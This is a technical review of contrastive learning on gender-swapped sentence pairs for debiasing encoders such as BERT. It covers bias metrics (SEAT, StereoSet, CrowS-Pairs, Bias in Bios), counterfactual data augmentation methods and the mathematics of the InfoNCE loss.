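# Removing gender bias from language model encodings by contrastive learning on gender-swapped sentences

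## Sentence encodings, gender bias and the scores that measure it

A sentence encoding is the set of numbers a computer uses to represent a sentence. It is gender-biased when it associates gender with something that has no necessary connection to it, such as an occupation or a school subject. Software that sorts, ranks or classifies text often works from encodings rather than words, so the bias can affect its output. Since 2021 several research groups have tried to remove this bias by contrastive learning. They copy a sentence, swap the gendered words in the copy ("he" for "she", "father" for "mother"), and train a network to give the two versions almost identical encodings while giving unrelated sentences distinct ones. The founding results, from 2021 to 2023, are for networks that are tiny by 2026 standards.

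### From text to vectors

An encoder is a pretrained neural network that turns text into vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers. The vector for a sentence is called its encoding. Most of the experiments use BERT, an encoder from Google. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes a base version with 110 million adjustable parameters, which splits text into words and pieces of words and produces a vector of 768 numbers for each piece. Researchers commonly use the vector for a special marker at the front of the input to represent the whole sentence. Devlin and colleagues add in a footnote that this vector is not a meaningful sentence representation until the model has been fine-tuned, that is, trained further on a particular task.

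BERT learns about gender indirectly, by predicting words in about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia. The training procedure picks 15% of the word pieces at random, hides most of them, and adjusts the parameters so that the network assigns a higher probability to the original pieces, given the words on both sides. Suppose the hidden word is the pronoun in "The nurse said that ___ would be late". If nurses in the training text are mostly "she", the network will make fewer errors by giving "she" a higher probability, and it can only do so if its vector for "nurse" contains some information about gender. The same applies to "science", "engineer" and "poetry". Learning either grammatical or social patterns reduces the error, and the training procedure cannot distinguish between them.

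Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied an older kind of model that gives each word one fixed vector. Such models learn from all the contexts in which a word occurs, not just from how often two words appear side by side. They point out that "male nurse" is several times more frequent in text than "female nurse", presumably because writers leave the expected gender unsaid, yet the vector for "nurse" lies closer to "female" than to "male".

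"Closer" here usually means a higher cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator divides out their lengths, so only direction counts. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Bias is suggested when "nurse" lies at unequal distances from "woman" and "man". Closeness to "woman" is not enough by itself, as Bolukbasi and colleagues note, because "nurse" also lies fairly close to "man" (all three are words for people).

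BERT shows the same pattern. *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2020) averaged BERT's encodings of each word over many sentences and plotted the averages in two dimensions. "Science" and "technology" were closer to "man", while "literature" and "art" were closer to "woman". *MABEL* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2022) produced a similar plot. Reducing 768 dimensions to two distorts distances, so these plots illustrate the pattern more than they measure it. The tests below use the full vectors or the model's word probabilities.

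### Associations and decisions

The most tangible harm from encodings comes when a program uses them to choose among people, so He and colleagues distinguish representational bias (a spurious link between a group and a concept) from allocational bias (a system that works systematically better for one group than for another). Bolukbasi and colleagues give a hypothetical example of representational bias leading to allocational bias. Carnegie Mellon University listed 127 computer science doctoral students on nearly identical web pages that differed only in the names. A search engine that used word vectors to judge relevance would rank the page of a student named John above that of a student named Mary, because the vectors place computer science terms closer to male names.

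Biased associations in an encoder do not always lead to biased decisions. A classifier trained on top of the encoder learns its own weights, which may ignore an association or magnify it, so how well one kind of bias predicts the other has to be tested. Researchers therefore measure both, using SEAT, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs for associations inside the model and the gender gap on Bias in Bios for a classifier's decisions.

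### SEAT

The Sentence Encoder Association Test comes from May, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*. They took an existing test for single words and put each word into sentences with next to no content of their own, such as "This is ___." or "___ is here." A test needs four sets of these sentences. For science and gender, let $X$ hold sentences with science words, $Y$ sentences with arts words, $A$ sentences with male terms and $B$ sentences with female terms. The first step is to compute, for each sentence $w$ in $X$ or $Y$, how much closer it lies to the male set than to the female set:

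$$s(w,A,B)=\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

The effect size then compares the science sentences with the arts sentences:

$$d=\frac{\bar s_X-\bar s_Y}{\sigma}$$

Here $\bar s_X$ is the average of $s(w,A,B)$ over the science sentences, $\bar s_Y$ is its average over the arts sentences, and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation over both sets combined. Zero means no measured association. A positive value here means that science is associated with men and arts with women, and a negative value means the reverse. Suppose the science sentences average $s=0.03$, the arts sentences average $-0.01$, and the standard deviation over all of them is 0.05. Then $d=0.04/0.05=0.8$. The effect size is large even though the cosines differ by only a few hundredths, because dividing by the standard deviation makes it measure how cleanly the two sets separate, regardless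 of the absolute distance between them. To check whether the difference could be due to chance, May and colleagues reshuffle the sentences of $X$ and $Y$ into random halves and count how often a random split gives a bigger difference than the real one.

Papers on gender usually run six such tests (career against family, mathematics against arts, and science against arts, each once with first names and once with words like "he" and "she") and average the absolute values. These averages can't be compared across papers. Liang and colleagues report 0.354 for the base version of BERT, while *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy, 2021) reports 0.620 for what is nominally the same encoder. A drop in the SEAT score is therefore informative only against a baseline from the same set-up. Even then, May and colleagues warn that the test can detect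 bias but cannot establish its absence.

### StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs

The other two association tests leave the geometry of the vectors alone and look at which words the model finds probable. Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020), in *StereoSet*, had crowdworkers in the United States write sentences with a gap and three ways to fill it. One gender item reads "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", with "soft" as the stereotype, "determined" as the anti-stereotype and "fish" as the unrelated word. The full set has 16,995 items on gender, profession, race and religion; work on gender debiasing generally uses only the gender items of this fill-in form. *StereoSet* defines three scores:

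- LM, the language modelling score, is the percentage of cases in which the model gives a sensible filling a higher probability than the unrelated one. The ideal is 100.
- SS, the stereotype score, is the percentage of cases in which the model gives the stereotype a higher probability than the anti-stereotype. The ideal is 50.
- ICAT (for "idealized context association test") combines the two:

$$\text{ICAT}=\text{LM}\times\frac{\min(\text{SS},\,100-\text{SS})}{50}$$

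ICAT is LM multiplied by a fraction, which is the smaller of SS and 100 − SS, divided by 50. The fraction equals 1 when SS is 50 and falls to 0 when the model always picks the stereotype or always avoids it. He et al. report an LM of 84.80 and an SS of 56.92 for MABEL, a contrastively trained version of BERT. The fraction is therefore 43.08 / 50 = 0.8616, which gives an ICAT of 73.06. The printed value is 73.07, probably because He et al. average over three runs. Untreated BERT has an LM of 84.17 and an SS of 60.28, so its ICAT is 66.86.

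ICAT combines the two scores because SS alone is easy to satisfy. A model that picks fillings at random chooses the stereotype half the time, so its SS is a perfect 50. Its LM is also 50, because it chooses "fish" over a sensible word half the time, and its ICAT is 50 × 50 / 50 = 50. He and colleagues got a similar result when they rebuilt FairFil, an earlier contrastive method, and ran it on StereoSet. Its SS of 50.93 looks nearly unbiased, but its LM of 44.85 is worse than guessing. An SS near 50 therefore means little without the LM. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) still treats StereoSet as foundational, but notes that it doesn't show where in a model the stereotypes are.

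*CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020) contains 1,508 pairs of whole sentences, 262 of them on gender, that differ only in the words that identify the group. One pair consists of "It was a very important discovery, one you wouldn't expect from a female astrophysicist" and the same sentence with "male". The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model rates the more stereotyped sentence as more likely, and the ideal is 50. BERT scored 58.0 on the gender pairs, or 152 of 262, compared with 131 for an even split. With so few pairs, a different result on one pair moves the score by almost 0.4 points.

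Papers compute "more likely" in two ways. Nangia and colleagues hide the shared words one at a time and add up their log-probabilities, leaving the group words visible. They chose this because a name like "John" may be more probable than "Shaniqua" only because it is more common in the training text. Meade and colleagues, and later He and colleagues, instead compare the probabilities of the group words, as StereoSet does, out of concern that the original method is badly calibrated. BERT's gender score under the second method is 57.25, so the choice hardly matters for the baseline, but the two methods could give different results for a debiased model. The survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) lists the minimal difference within each pair as a major strength of the dataset and its short, isolated sentences as a limitation, since they cannot capture bias that emerges only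 over a longer passage.

### The gap on Bias in Bios

For decisions the standard material is a collection of online biographies by De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*. They extracted 397,340 biographies in English from a public crawl of the web, covering 28 occupations. The opening sentence ("Nancy Lee is a registered nurse") supplies the occupation label, the pronouns supply a binary gender label, and a classifier has to predict the occupation from the remaining text. The true-positive rate (TPR) for women surgeons is the share of women surgeons whom the classifier correctly labels as surgeons. For an occupation $y$ the gap is

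$$\text{Gap}_{y}=\text{TPR}_{\text{female},y}-\text{TPR}_{\text{male},y}$$

One of their classifiers, a simple one that only registers which words occur, recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female surgeons, a gap of −16.5 percentage points (women minus men). Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those it recognised, so a recruiter who used it to find surgeons would start from a pool even more male than the profession. Across occupations, the gap correlated at 0.85 with the share of women.

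Later papers summarize the 28 gaps in two ways, which can give very different impressions. For BERT, He and colleagues report an overall gap of 1.189 and a root-mean-square gap of 0.144. The first is in percentage points and nearly matches the difference in accuracy between men (84.69%) and women (83.50%). The second is a fraction, equal to 14.4 percentage points, and is the square root of the average squared gap across occupations. If accuracy for women is 15 points lower than for men in one occupation and 15 points higher in another, the two gaps can cancel in the overall figure, but both count in full towards the root-mean-square. The root-mean-square gap is therefore more informative about whether a model treats men and women equally within occupations such as surgeon and nurse.

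De-Arteaga and colleagues also tried deleting first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr" from the text before giving it to the classifier. This narrowed the gaps but did not close them. On a sample balanced by gender and occupation, a classifier could still predict the person's gender from the remaining words with 65.5% to 68.2% accuracy, depending on the model, where chance is 50%.

### Subtracting a gender direction

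If deleting words is not enough, one can alter the vectors. Bolukbasi and colleagues had found that a low-dimensional part of the word-vector space captures much of the gender bias; along the axis from "she" to "he", "homemaker" and "nurse" lie near one end and "maestro" and "skipper" near the other. Sent-Debias, the method of Liang and colleagues, carries this over to sentences. They start from word pairs such as "man" and "woman", find natural sentences that contain one member of a pair (in Wikipedia articles, film reviews, Reddit posts, television dialogue and opinion videos), and produce the counterpart sentence by swapping the word. They encode all of these and apply principal component analysis, a standard technique for finding the directions along which a cloud of points varies most. The leading directions $v_1,\dots,v_k$ stand for gender. From every new encoding $h$ they then subtract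 the part that lies along them:

$$\hat h = h-\sum_{j=1}^{k}\langle h,v_j\rangle\,v_j$$

The method leaves the encoder unchanged. BERT's average SEAT effect fell from 0.354 to 0.256, though one of the six tests worsened from 0.108 to −0.437. Accuracy on a sentiment task dropped from 92.7% to 89.1%. Part of this drop may come from subtracting gender from every sentence. Liang and colleagues say gender should stay in a sentence like "she gave birth to me", but they had no reliable way to identify such sentences.

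Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2021) object in *FairFil* that the method makes the strong assumption that bias in the encoding space is linear. Subtraction removes only what lies along a few straight directions. An encoder could, for example, give two numbers in the vector the same sign for sentences about men and opposite signs for sentences about women. The male and female encodings could then have the same average, and no single direction would represent gender, yet a small neural network could easily identify it.

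## How gender-swapped sentence pairs are made

Contrastive training requires thousands of gender-swapped sentence pairs, but no assumption about where an encoding represents gender or whether it does so along a straight line. Each pair consists of a sentence and a copy that replaces every gendered word with its counterpart. Researchers generate the pairs with a program, which in the simplest version works from ordinary text and a list of gendered word pairs.

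### Swapping with a word list

Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Tuning Pushes Farther, Contrastive Learning Pulls Closer*, print the list behind their method, CCPA. It has only ten pairs. Three are pronouns (he/she, his/her and himself/herself), one is a pair of first names (John/Mary), and the other six are general words for people, such as man/woman, father/mother and guy/gal. The program picks out the sentences that contain a listed word, replaces every listed word with its partner and leaves the rest alone. Cheng and colleagues state the same rule formally for FairFil. Write the sentence as the words $w^1,\dots,w^L$, let $P$ be the set of positions that hold a listed word, and let $r(w)$ be the partner of $w$. The words of the copy are then

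$$v^l=\begin{cases} r(w^l) & \text{if } l\in P\\ w^l & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The paper's example is "He is good at playing his basketball". The listed gendered words are "He" and "his", in positions 1 and 6, so the gender-swapped copy is "She is good at playing her basketball".

The rule works only if every listed word has exactly one partner, but "her" has two, "his" when it is a possessive and "him" when it is an object. The correct copy of "Her teacher was proud of her" is therefore "His teacher was proud of him". A program that followed CCPA's printed list exactly would instead produce "His teacher was proud of his". The list also omits "him", so the program would turn "His teacher was proud of him" into "Her teacher was proud of him". This error is harder to spot because the sentence is grammatical, though only one of the two pronouns is swapped.

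The resulting training sets are far smaller than the 3.3 billion words used to train BERT. Cheng and colleagues trained FairFil on 183,060 sentences. For MABEL, He and colleagues used about 134,000 entailment pairs (two sentences, the first of which implies the second) and swapped the gendered words in both sentences. Li and colleagues trained CCPA on only 10,510 sentences, drawn from the same kinds of sources as FairFil's. They consider this an advantage because they want CCPA to work without a large corpus.

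### Counterfactual data augmentation

Gender swapping was in use before it was applied to contrastive learning. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, introduced it as counterfactual data augmentation (CDA), which adds a swapped copy of each training example, keeps the correct answer the same, and trains on both. One of their targets was coreference resolution, which means working out which expressions in a text refer to the same person. Their systems linked "doctor" more strongly to "he" than to "she". That preference doesn't help a system find the answer if the training data contain both versions with the same answer. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, independently developed much the same technique.

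Lu and colleagues' list has 124 pairs, including actor/actress, governor/matron and stags/hinds, but it lacks himself/herself, which is one of CCPA's ten pairs. They used part-of-speech tags, which mark each word's grammatical role, to decide whether "her" should become "him" or "his". They left a gendered word alone if it referred to someone with a proper name, because otherwise "Queen Elizabeth" would become "King Elizabeth".

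This careful version reduced bias less than a crude one that swapped everything. Lu and colleagues tested both on a small language model trained on 36,718 sentences, about 7,579 of which contained a gendered word. They measured how differently the model rated an occupation after "He is a" and after "She is a". The average difference fell from 0.054 to 0.029 with careful swapping and to 0.008 with crude swapping. The test favored crude swapping, because Lu and colleagues made the test sentences by the same crude rule. But crude swapping did not noticeably harm the model. Perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts a text, rose from 83.39 to 83.63 with crude swapping and to 84.03 with careful swapping. Lu and colleagues attributed the difference to chance.

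Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) point out in *It's All in the Name* that the exception for names can reinforce gender bias. Suppose a text introduces Tom and continues "He is a successful and powerful executive". Because "he" refers to Tom, the copy keeps "he", and the training text links "he" with "executive" twice. They therefore swap the names as well. They took the 2,500 most frequent first names of each gender from US Social Security records and paired them by both how common each name is and how strongly it is associated with one gender. Frequency alone might pair John with Taylor, a name that both men and women have, so the swap would often leave the gender unchanged. Gender alone might pair James with the much rarer Sybil. "Sybil" would then appear almost entirely in contexts originally about men, and would itself become a male signal. For names that are also ordinary words,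 such as Rose or Mark, they used software that recognises names in context.

"It's All in the Name" proposes swapping each document with probability one half instead of adding a swapped copy. Adding copies makes almost every word appear an even number of times, which doesn't happen in natural text. Contrastive methods can't use this approach because they need the original and swapped versions as a pair.

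Hall Maudslay and colleagues tested these methods on older word vectors, which give each word one fixed vector. Swapping with names and substitution gave an average effect size of 0.95 on the single-word forerunner of SEAT, compared with 1.39 for the best swapping method without names. Swapping also did less damage than subtracting a gender direction. On legitimate analogies such as "boy is to girl as nephew is to niece", vectors from untreated news text had a 9.3% error rate. The best subtraction variant raised it to 27.1%, while swapping lowered it slightly. Plenty of gender information still survived, and in the Wikipedia vectors a classifier could recover which gender a previously biased word had leaned towards 88.9% of the time.

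Longer lists also have problems. Hall Maudslay and colleagues note that pairing "manager" with "manageress" perpetuates a male reading of a word that has become neutral. Spelling variants such as "mum" and "mom" are easy to miss, words like "breastfeed" have no counterpart, and a list of pairs leaves out non-binary people.

### Languages with grammatical gender

Swapping the gender of an English sentence mostly changes pronouns, titles and some nouns. In Spanish, "El ingeniero alemán es muy experto" (the German engineer is very skilled) becomes "La ingeniera alemana es muy experta". Four of the six words change, so a word list that only pairs "ingeniero" with "ingeniera" would leave the sentence ungrammatical.

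*Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology* (Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues, 2019) describes a four-step method for making gender-swapped sentences. A program first works out the sentence's grammatical structure and the dictionary form of each word. It then changes the gender of one noun that denotes a person. Next, a statistical model identifies which other words must change to agree with that noun. It scores how well the grammatical labels of each linked pair of words, such as an adjective and its noun, agree, and looks for the best-scoring set of labels for the whole sentence, with a built-in preference for changing as little as possible. Finally, an inflection model produces the new word forms, for example turning "experto" plus the label "feminine singular" into "experta".

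Native speakers prepared correct gender-swapped copies of 136 Spanish and 111 Hebrew sentences for comparison. Not counting the noun that started the change, the method got about 90% of word forms right in Spanish and 87% in Hebrew, compared with 86% and 84% for hand-written agreement rules. These figures are inflated because many words in a sentence need no change. The method changed only about 74% of the gender labels that needed changing in Spanish and 63% in Hebrew. In a typical failure, the model may leave "escritor" masculine in "él es un ingeniero y escritor" (he is an engineer and a writer) because it cannot tell that both nouns describe the same man. Even so, training language models for Spanish, Hebrew, French and Italian on the method's copies reduced gender stereotyping by a factor of 2.5 on average, with no loss of grammaticality.

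### Copies written by a model

Even in English, swapping words from a list without regard to context can produce errors. Tokpo and Calders (2023), in *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation*, used Hall Maudslay and colleagues' lists of words and names to swap gender in the biographies from Bias in Bios. "Memory received her Bachelor and Masters of Accountancy" became "Memory received his Spinster and Mistresses of Accountancy". Another copy changed "Laura" to "Anthony" but kept "teaching herself". Such errors seem fairly rare. Gupta, Dhamala and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal*, checked their own word-list copies by hand and judged 96% correct. At that rate, FairFil's training set would contain about 7,300 faulty copies.

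Several groups have therefore replaced the list with a neural network, or used one to correct the list's output. They tested the copies as extra training text for language models and classifiers. They didn't use them in contrastive training, so the results show how good the copies are but not how much they would help a method like FairFil.

Tokpo and Calders's generator, MBCDA, starts from the faulty copies that word-list swapping produces. One pretrained network (ELECTRA) flags words that look out of place, and another (BART) replaces them with more plausible text. A gender classifier then discards copies whose gender has not changed. The remaining pairs are used to train a second BART model to rewrite whole sentences. Training penalizes outputs that keep the original gender. When Tokpo and Calders trained the generator on uncorrected word-list copies instead, the share of biographies that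 changed gender fell from 99% to 66%.

*FairFlow* (Tokpo and Calders, 2024) also builds its list automatically. The user supplies a single pair, "she" and "he". A classifier trained on BERT's vectors for those two words finds other gendered words in a large body of text. To find a partner for each word, a reversible network transforms its vector so that only some of the numbers encode gender. The program replaces those numbers with the average for the other gender, then runs the network backwards to get the partner word. The list has sensible entries like emperor/empress and tenor/soprano, but it also pairs "human" with "female". First names still come from the pairing by Hall Maudslay and colleagues. The remaining steps are similar to those of MBCDA, without the penalty.

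The table compares both generators with the plain word-and-name list. "Changed" is the share of copies that a gender classifier assigned to the other gender. The two papers scored perplexity with different models, so only figures within a row are comparable.

| Generator and text | Perplexity, original | Perplexity, word list | Perplexity, generator | Changed, word list | Changed, generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
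| MBCDA, biographies | 56.6 | 59.8 | 59.7 | 98.7% | 99.0% |
| MBCDA, online comments | 100.8 | 109.5 | 92.8 | 75.7% | 76.3% |
| FairFlow, biographies | 41.0 | 43.5 | 39.9 | 98.6% | 98.5% |
| FairFlow, online comments | 69.7 | 76.4 | 64.0 | 79.0% | 70.7% |
| FairFlow, court cases | 32.9 | 33.7 | 33.3 | 75.1% | 76.5% |

The generators' output is more fluent than the word list's, most clearly on online comments, but FairFlow also missed more of the gender there. The classifier is imprecise outside biographies and assigned the wrong gender to 36% of the unaltered court cases. Three of the five perplexities are lower than those of the human originals, which suggests that the generators change more than gender. In the printed samples, for example, MBCDA changed a "Bachelor of Nursing" to a "Master of Nursing" and the cookbook title "Eat This Again" to "Eat That Again", which a word list would have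 left alone.

Better-written copies also did little more for fairness than word-list copies. Tokpo and Calders trained classifiers to sort the biographies into male-dominated and female-dominated occupations, using data they had deliberately skewed. In the 2023 experiments, the gap in true-positive rates between men and women fell from 10.5 percentage points to 4.5 with word-list copies and 4.3 with MBCDA. In the 2024 experiments, it fell from 13.3 to 5.5 with the word list and 5.7 with FairFlow.

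### Editing the encoding and reading it back

Gender shows in more than the words anyone would think to list. Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024), in *Intervention Lens*, try to catch the rest by working on the encoding. They encode a biography $s$, apply an edit $f$ to the vector, and turn the result back into text:

$$s'=\text{enc}^{-1}\big(f(\text{enc}(s))\big)$$

The vector can only be converted back to text approximately. A language model generates a text from the vector, encodes that text, compares the two vectors and revises the text, up to 20 times. To edit the vector, Avitan and colleagues used either LEACE, which removes any gender information a linear classifier could use, or MiMiC, which changes the encodings of one gender so that their average and spread match those of the other.

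After MiMiC's edits, human readers took 82% of the originally female biographies to be about men, up from 3%, and 86% of the originally male ones to be about women, up from 10%. After LEACE, which should have left the gender unclear, readers took 66% of the female biographies to be about men and found only 8% unclear. The edited biographies had no higher perplexity than the originals. Readers found the originals more readable than MiMiC's female-to-male edits, but not more readable than its male-to-female ones.

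These copies differ from the original much more than copies made with a word list. Dates and places change even without an edit. The edit also introduces stereotypes. "Dr." often becomes "Ms." when a male doctor is made female, and "developer" becomes more frequent when women are changed to men. In one example, a Florida lawyer named Barry Wax becomes Ms. Wax, and the copy adds that she practices family law. It is doubtful that two such texts should receive the same encoding, but the copies were useful as extra training data. They reduced the root-mean-square gap of an occupation classifier from 14.3 points to 12.1 with MiMiC and to 10.6 with a stronger version of the edit. Deleting overt gender words from the originals gave a gap of 11.2 points.

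### Context-CDA

In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026), Parihar, Parde and colleagues return to swapping words from a list, but then have a much larger model, Llama-3-8B (8 billion parameters), rephrase the swapped copy with more context. They worry that a model trained on simplistic swapped sentences gets worse at ordinary language.

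Some of the results are too convoluted for a small model to learn from. To find them, Parihar and colleagues sample several rephrasings of each copy $x$, sort them into groups $C_1,\dots,C_n$ with the same meaning, and use the small model's probabilities for these groups to compute the semantic entropy:

$$SE(x)\approx-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log p(C_j\mid x)$$

If all the rephrasings mean the same thing, they form one group with probability 1, and the entropy is 0. If they split evenly into four meanings, the entropy is $-\log 0.25\approx1.39$. The 30% of copies with the highest entropy are discarded.

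Parihar and colleagues then trained five small models further on the remaining copies. For BERT and GPT-2 they report these scores:

| Model and training | LM | SS | ICAT | CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, untreated | 79.87 | 59.95 | 63.96 | 58.01 |
| BERT, plain CDA | 68.41 | 58.55 | 56.71 | 54.96 |
| BERT, Context-CDA | 78.67 | 57.75 | 66.48 | 53.43 |
| GPT-2, untreated | 77.46 | 63.17 | 57.04 | 51.52 |
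| GPT-2, plain CDA | 69.61 | 57.34 | 59.39 | 50.01 |
| GPT-2, Context-CDA | 75.25 | 56.13 | 66.01 | 50.76 |

Context-CDA improves on plain CDA mostly in language ability. Plain CDA lowered BERT's LM score by more than 11 points, and Context-CDA recovered nearly all of them. Stereotype scores improved by about a point over plain CDA, but on CrowS-Pairs plain CDA left GPT-2 slightly closer to the ideal score of 50 than Context-CDA did. When Parihar and colleagues trained occupation classifiers on Bias in Bios, the gender gap was about the same with either kind of gender-swapped copy.

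## The noise contrastive loss and what it rewards

Unlike counterfactual data augmentation, contrastive methods directly compare each sentence's encoding with that of its gender-swapped copy. They do this with a loss function, a formula that scores the network's output and whose value training tries to minimize. The usual choice is InfoNCE, a noise contrastive loss that is small when a sentence's encoding matches that of its own copy much better than those of other sentences. An encoder can achieve a small loss by ignoring gender, but under some versions of the loss it can reduce it further by keeping gender information.

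### Telling data from noise

The idea behind InfoNCE comes from statistics. In *Noise-contrastive estimation*, Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2010) fit models that give each possible observation a score rather than a probability. Converting scores into probabilities requires dividing each one by the total over all possible observations, which is usually impossible to compute for data such as images. Noise contrastive estimation avoids computing this total by training a classifier to distinguish real data from artificial noise, drawn from a distribution the researcher chooses.

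Suppose the mixture has $\nu$ noise points for every data point, and let $p_d(u)$ and $p_n(u)$ be the probability densities of the data and the noise at a point $u$. The probability that $u$ is real is then

$$P(\text{data}\mid u)=\frac{p_d(u)}{p_d(u)+\nu\,p_n(u)}$$

With equal amounts of data and noise, a point that is four times as common in the data as in the noise has a 0.8 probability of being real. Conversely, a well-trained classifier that gives a point a 0.8 probability of being real has in effect estimated the ratio $p_d/p_n$ as 4. Multiplying that ratio by the known noise density gives an estimate of the data density.

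*Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics* (2012) gives the full theory, including advice on choosing the noise. If the noise looks nothing like the data, the classification is too easy and the classifier learns little about the data's structure. Using more noise points also improves the estimate. When the noise has the same distribution as the data, the variance of the estimate is twice the theoretical minimum with one noise point per data point, and 1.1 times the minimum with ten.

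### InfoNCE

*Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018) replaces the yes-or-no decision with a multiple-choice one. The network receives a context $c$, such as a stretch of recorded speech, and $N$ candidates for a later moment in the recording. One candidate, the positive, follows the context. The other $N-1$, the negatives, are random draws from the data that replace the artificial noise.

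The probability that candidate $i$ is the positive is proportional to $p(x_i\mid c)\prod_{l\neq i}p(x_l)$, because candidate $i$ must come from this context and all the others from the data at large. Dividing by $\prod_l p(x_l)$, which is the same for every $i$, leaves

$$P(i\text{ is the positive})=\frac{p(x_i\mid c)/p(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}p(x_j\mid c)/p(x_j)}$$

The ratio $p(x\mid c)/p(x)$ measures how much more likely $x$ is in context $c$ than in general. Minimizing InfoNCE trains the network to compute a function proportional to this ratio, without having to compute either probability.

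In gender debiasing, the context is the encoding $z_i$ of a sentence and the positive is the encoding $z'_i$ of its swapped copy. The negatives are usually the copies of the other sentences in the same batch, the group of sentences that the network processes in one training step. The loss for sentence $i$ is

$$L_i=-\log\frac{\exp\big(s(z_i,z'_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\big(s(z_i,z'_j)/\tau\big)}$$

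Here $s$ is the critic, the function that scores how well two encodings match, and $\tau$ is the temperature, a fixed number that sets how strongly differences in score affect the loss. The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right copy. As this probability approaches 1, the loss approaches 0.

Li and colleagues use cosine similarity as the critic in CCPA, while Cheng and colleagues train a critic alongside FairFil. Some trained critics process the two encodings separately and multiply the results. Others take both encodings as a single input, which is more flexible but slower. According to *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019), a batch of $N$ needs $2N$ passes through a network for separate processing and $N^2$ for joint processing, or 256 and 16,384 for a batch of 128. For debiasing, it matters more that cosine similarity measures only how similar two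 encodings are, while a trained critic can learn other relationships between them.

### What the temperature does

Suppose a sentence has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with its own copy, and 0.3 and 0.1 with two negatives. At a temperature of 0.1 the scores become 9, 3 and 1, and the loss is $\log(1+e^{-6}+e^{-8})\approx0.003$. At a temperature of 1 the loss is $\log(1+e^{-0.6}+e^{-0.8})\approx0.69$. With the same encodings, the model assigns the copy a probability of 99.7% at the low temperature but only 50% at the high one.

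A low temperature makes the loss depend mainly on the closest negatives. Adding a third negative with a cosine of 0.85 raises the loss from 0.003 to 0.48 at temperature 0.1, but only from 0.69 to 1.08 at temperature 1.

At a high temperature the loss cannot get close to zero, because a cosine cannot exceed 1. Li and colleagues trained CCPA with a temperature of 1 and batches of 32. Even if every sentence had the same encoding as its copy and lay at right angles to the other 31 sentences, the loss would be $\log(1+31e^{-1})\approx2.52$, compared with $\log 32\approx3.47$ for random guessing. (CCPA's formula compares each sentence with the other originals instead of their copies, but these two figures are the same apart from a constant.) Training therefore keeps pushing the other 31 sentences away, however well the encoder already separates them.

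### Collapse, alignment and uniformity

Without negatives, the loss would depend only on the similarity between a sentence and its copy. The network could then minimize it by giving every sentence the same encoding, which researchers call collapse. A collapsed encoder has no gender bias, but it is useless because no classifier could distinguish a surgeon's biography from an accountant's. Negatives prevent collapse because if all $N$ candidates have the same encoding, the model can only guess, and the loss is $\log N$. There are other ways to avoid collapse, such as training the network to make the numbers in each encoding uncorrelated with one another, but the debiasing methods mostly rely on negatives.

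Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, split what the loss rewards into two properties. Alignment means that the two members of a positive pair have nearly the same encoding. Uniformity means that the encodings as a whole spread out evenly in all directions. Let $f(x)$ be the encoding of $x$, scaled to length 1, so that the product of two encodings is their cosine. Wang and Isola proved that as the number of negatives $M$ grows, the loss minus $\log M$ approaches

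$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[f(x)\cdot f(y)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\log\mathbb{E}_{x^-}\,e^{f(x^-)\cdot f(x)/\tau}\Big]$$

The first term averages over positive pairs $(x,y)$ and is smallest when both members of each pair have identical encodings. The second compares each $x$ with random other inputs $x^-$ and is smallest when the encodings are perfectly uniform, if the encoder can achieve that. Scaling the encodings to length 1 matters because the network could otherwise lower the loss by lengthening all the vectors, which widens the gaps between scores without changing the vectors' directions.

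Wang and Isola measure uniformity as the logarithm of the average of $e^{-t\lVert f(x)-f(y)\rVert^2}$ over random pairs. With $t=2$, a collapsed encoder scores 0, while one that put every two sentences at right angles would score −4. They also trained networks directly on measures of alignment and uniformity, and the resulting encodings were about as useful as those trained with InfoNCE, or better.

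For swapped pairs, perfect alignment is the same as pairwise invariance, so "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor" get one encoding. Uniformity keeps that encoding apart from those of other sentences. Neither property determines which sentences should be neighbors. Wu, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *On Mutual Information in Contrastive Learning for Visual Representations*, point out that if a network learns only to spread images out, exchanging the encodings of any two images leaves the loss unchanged, so nothing places two pictures of dogs closer together than a picture of a dog and one of a truck.

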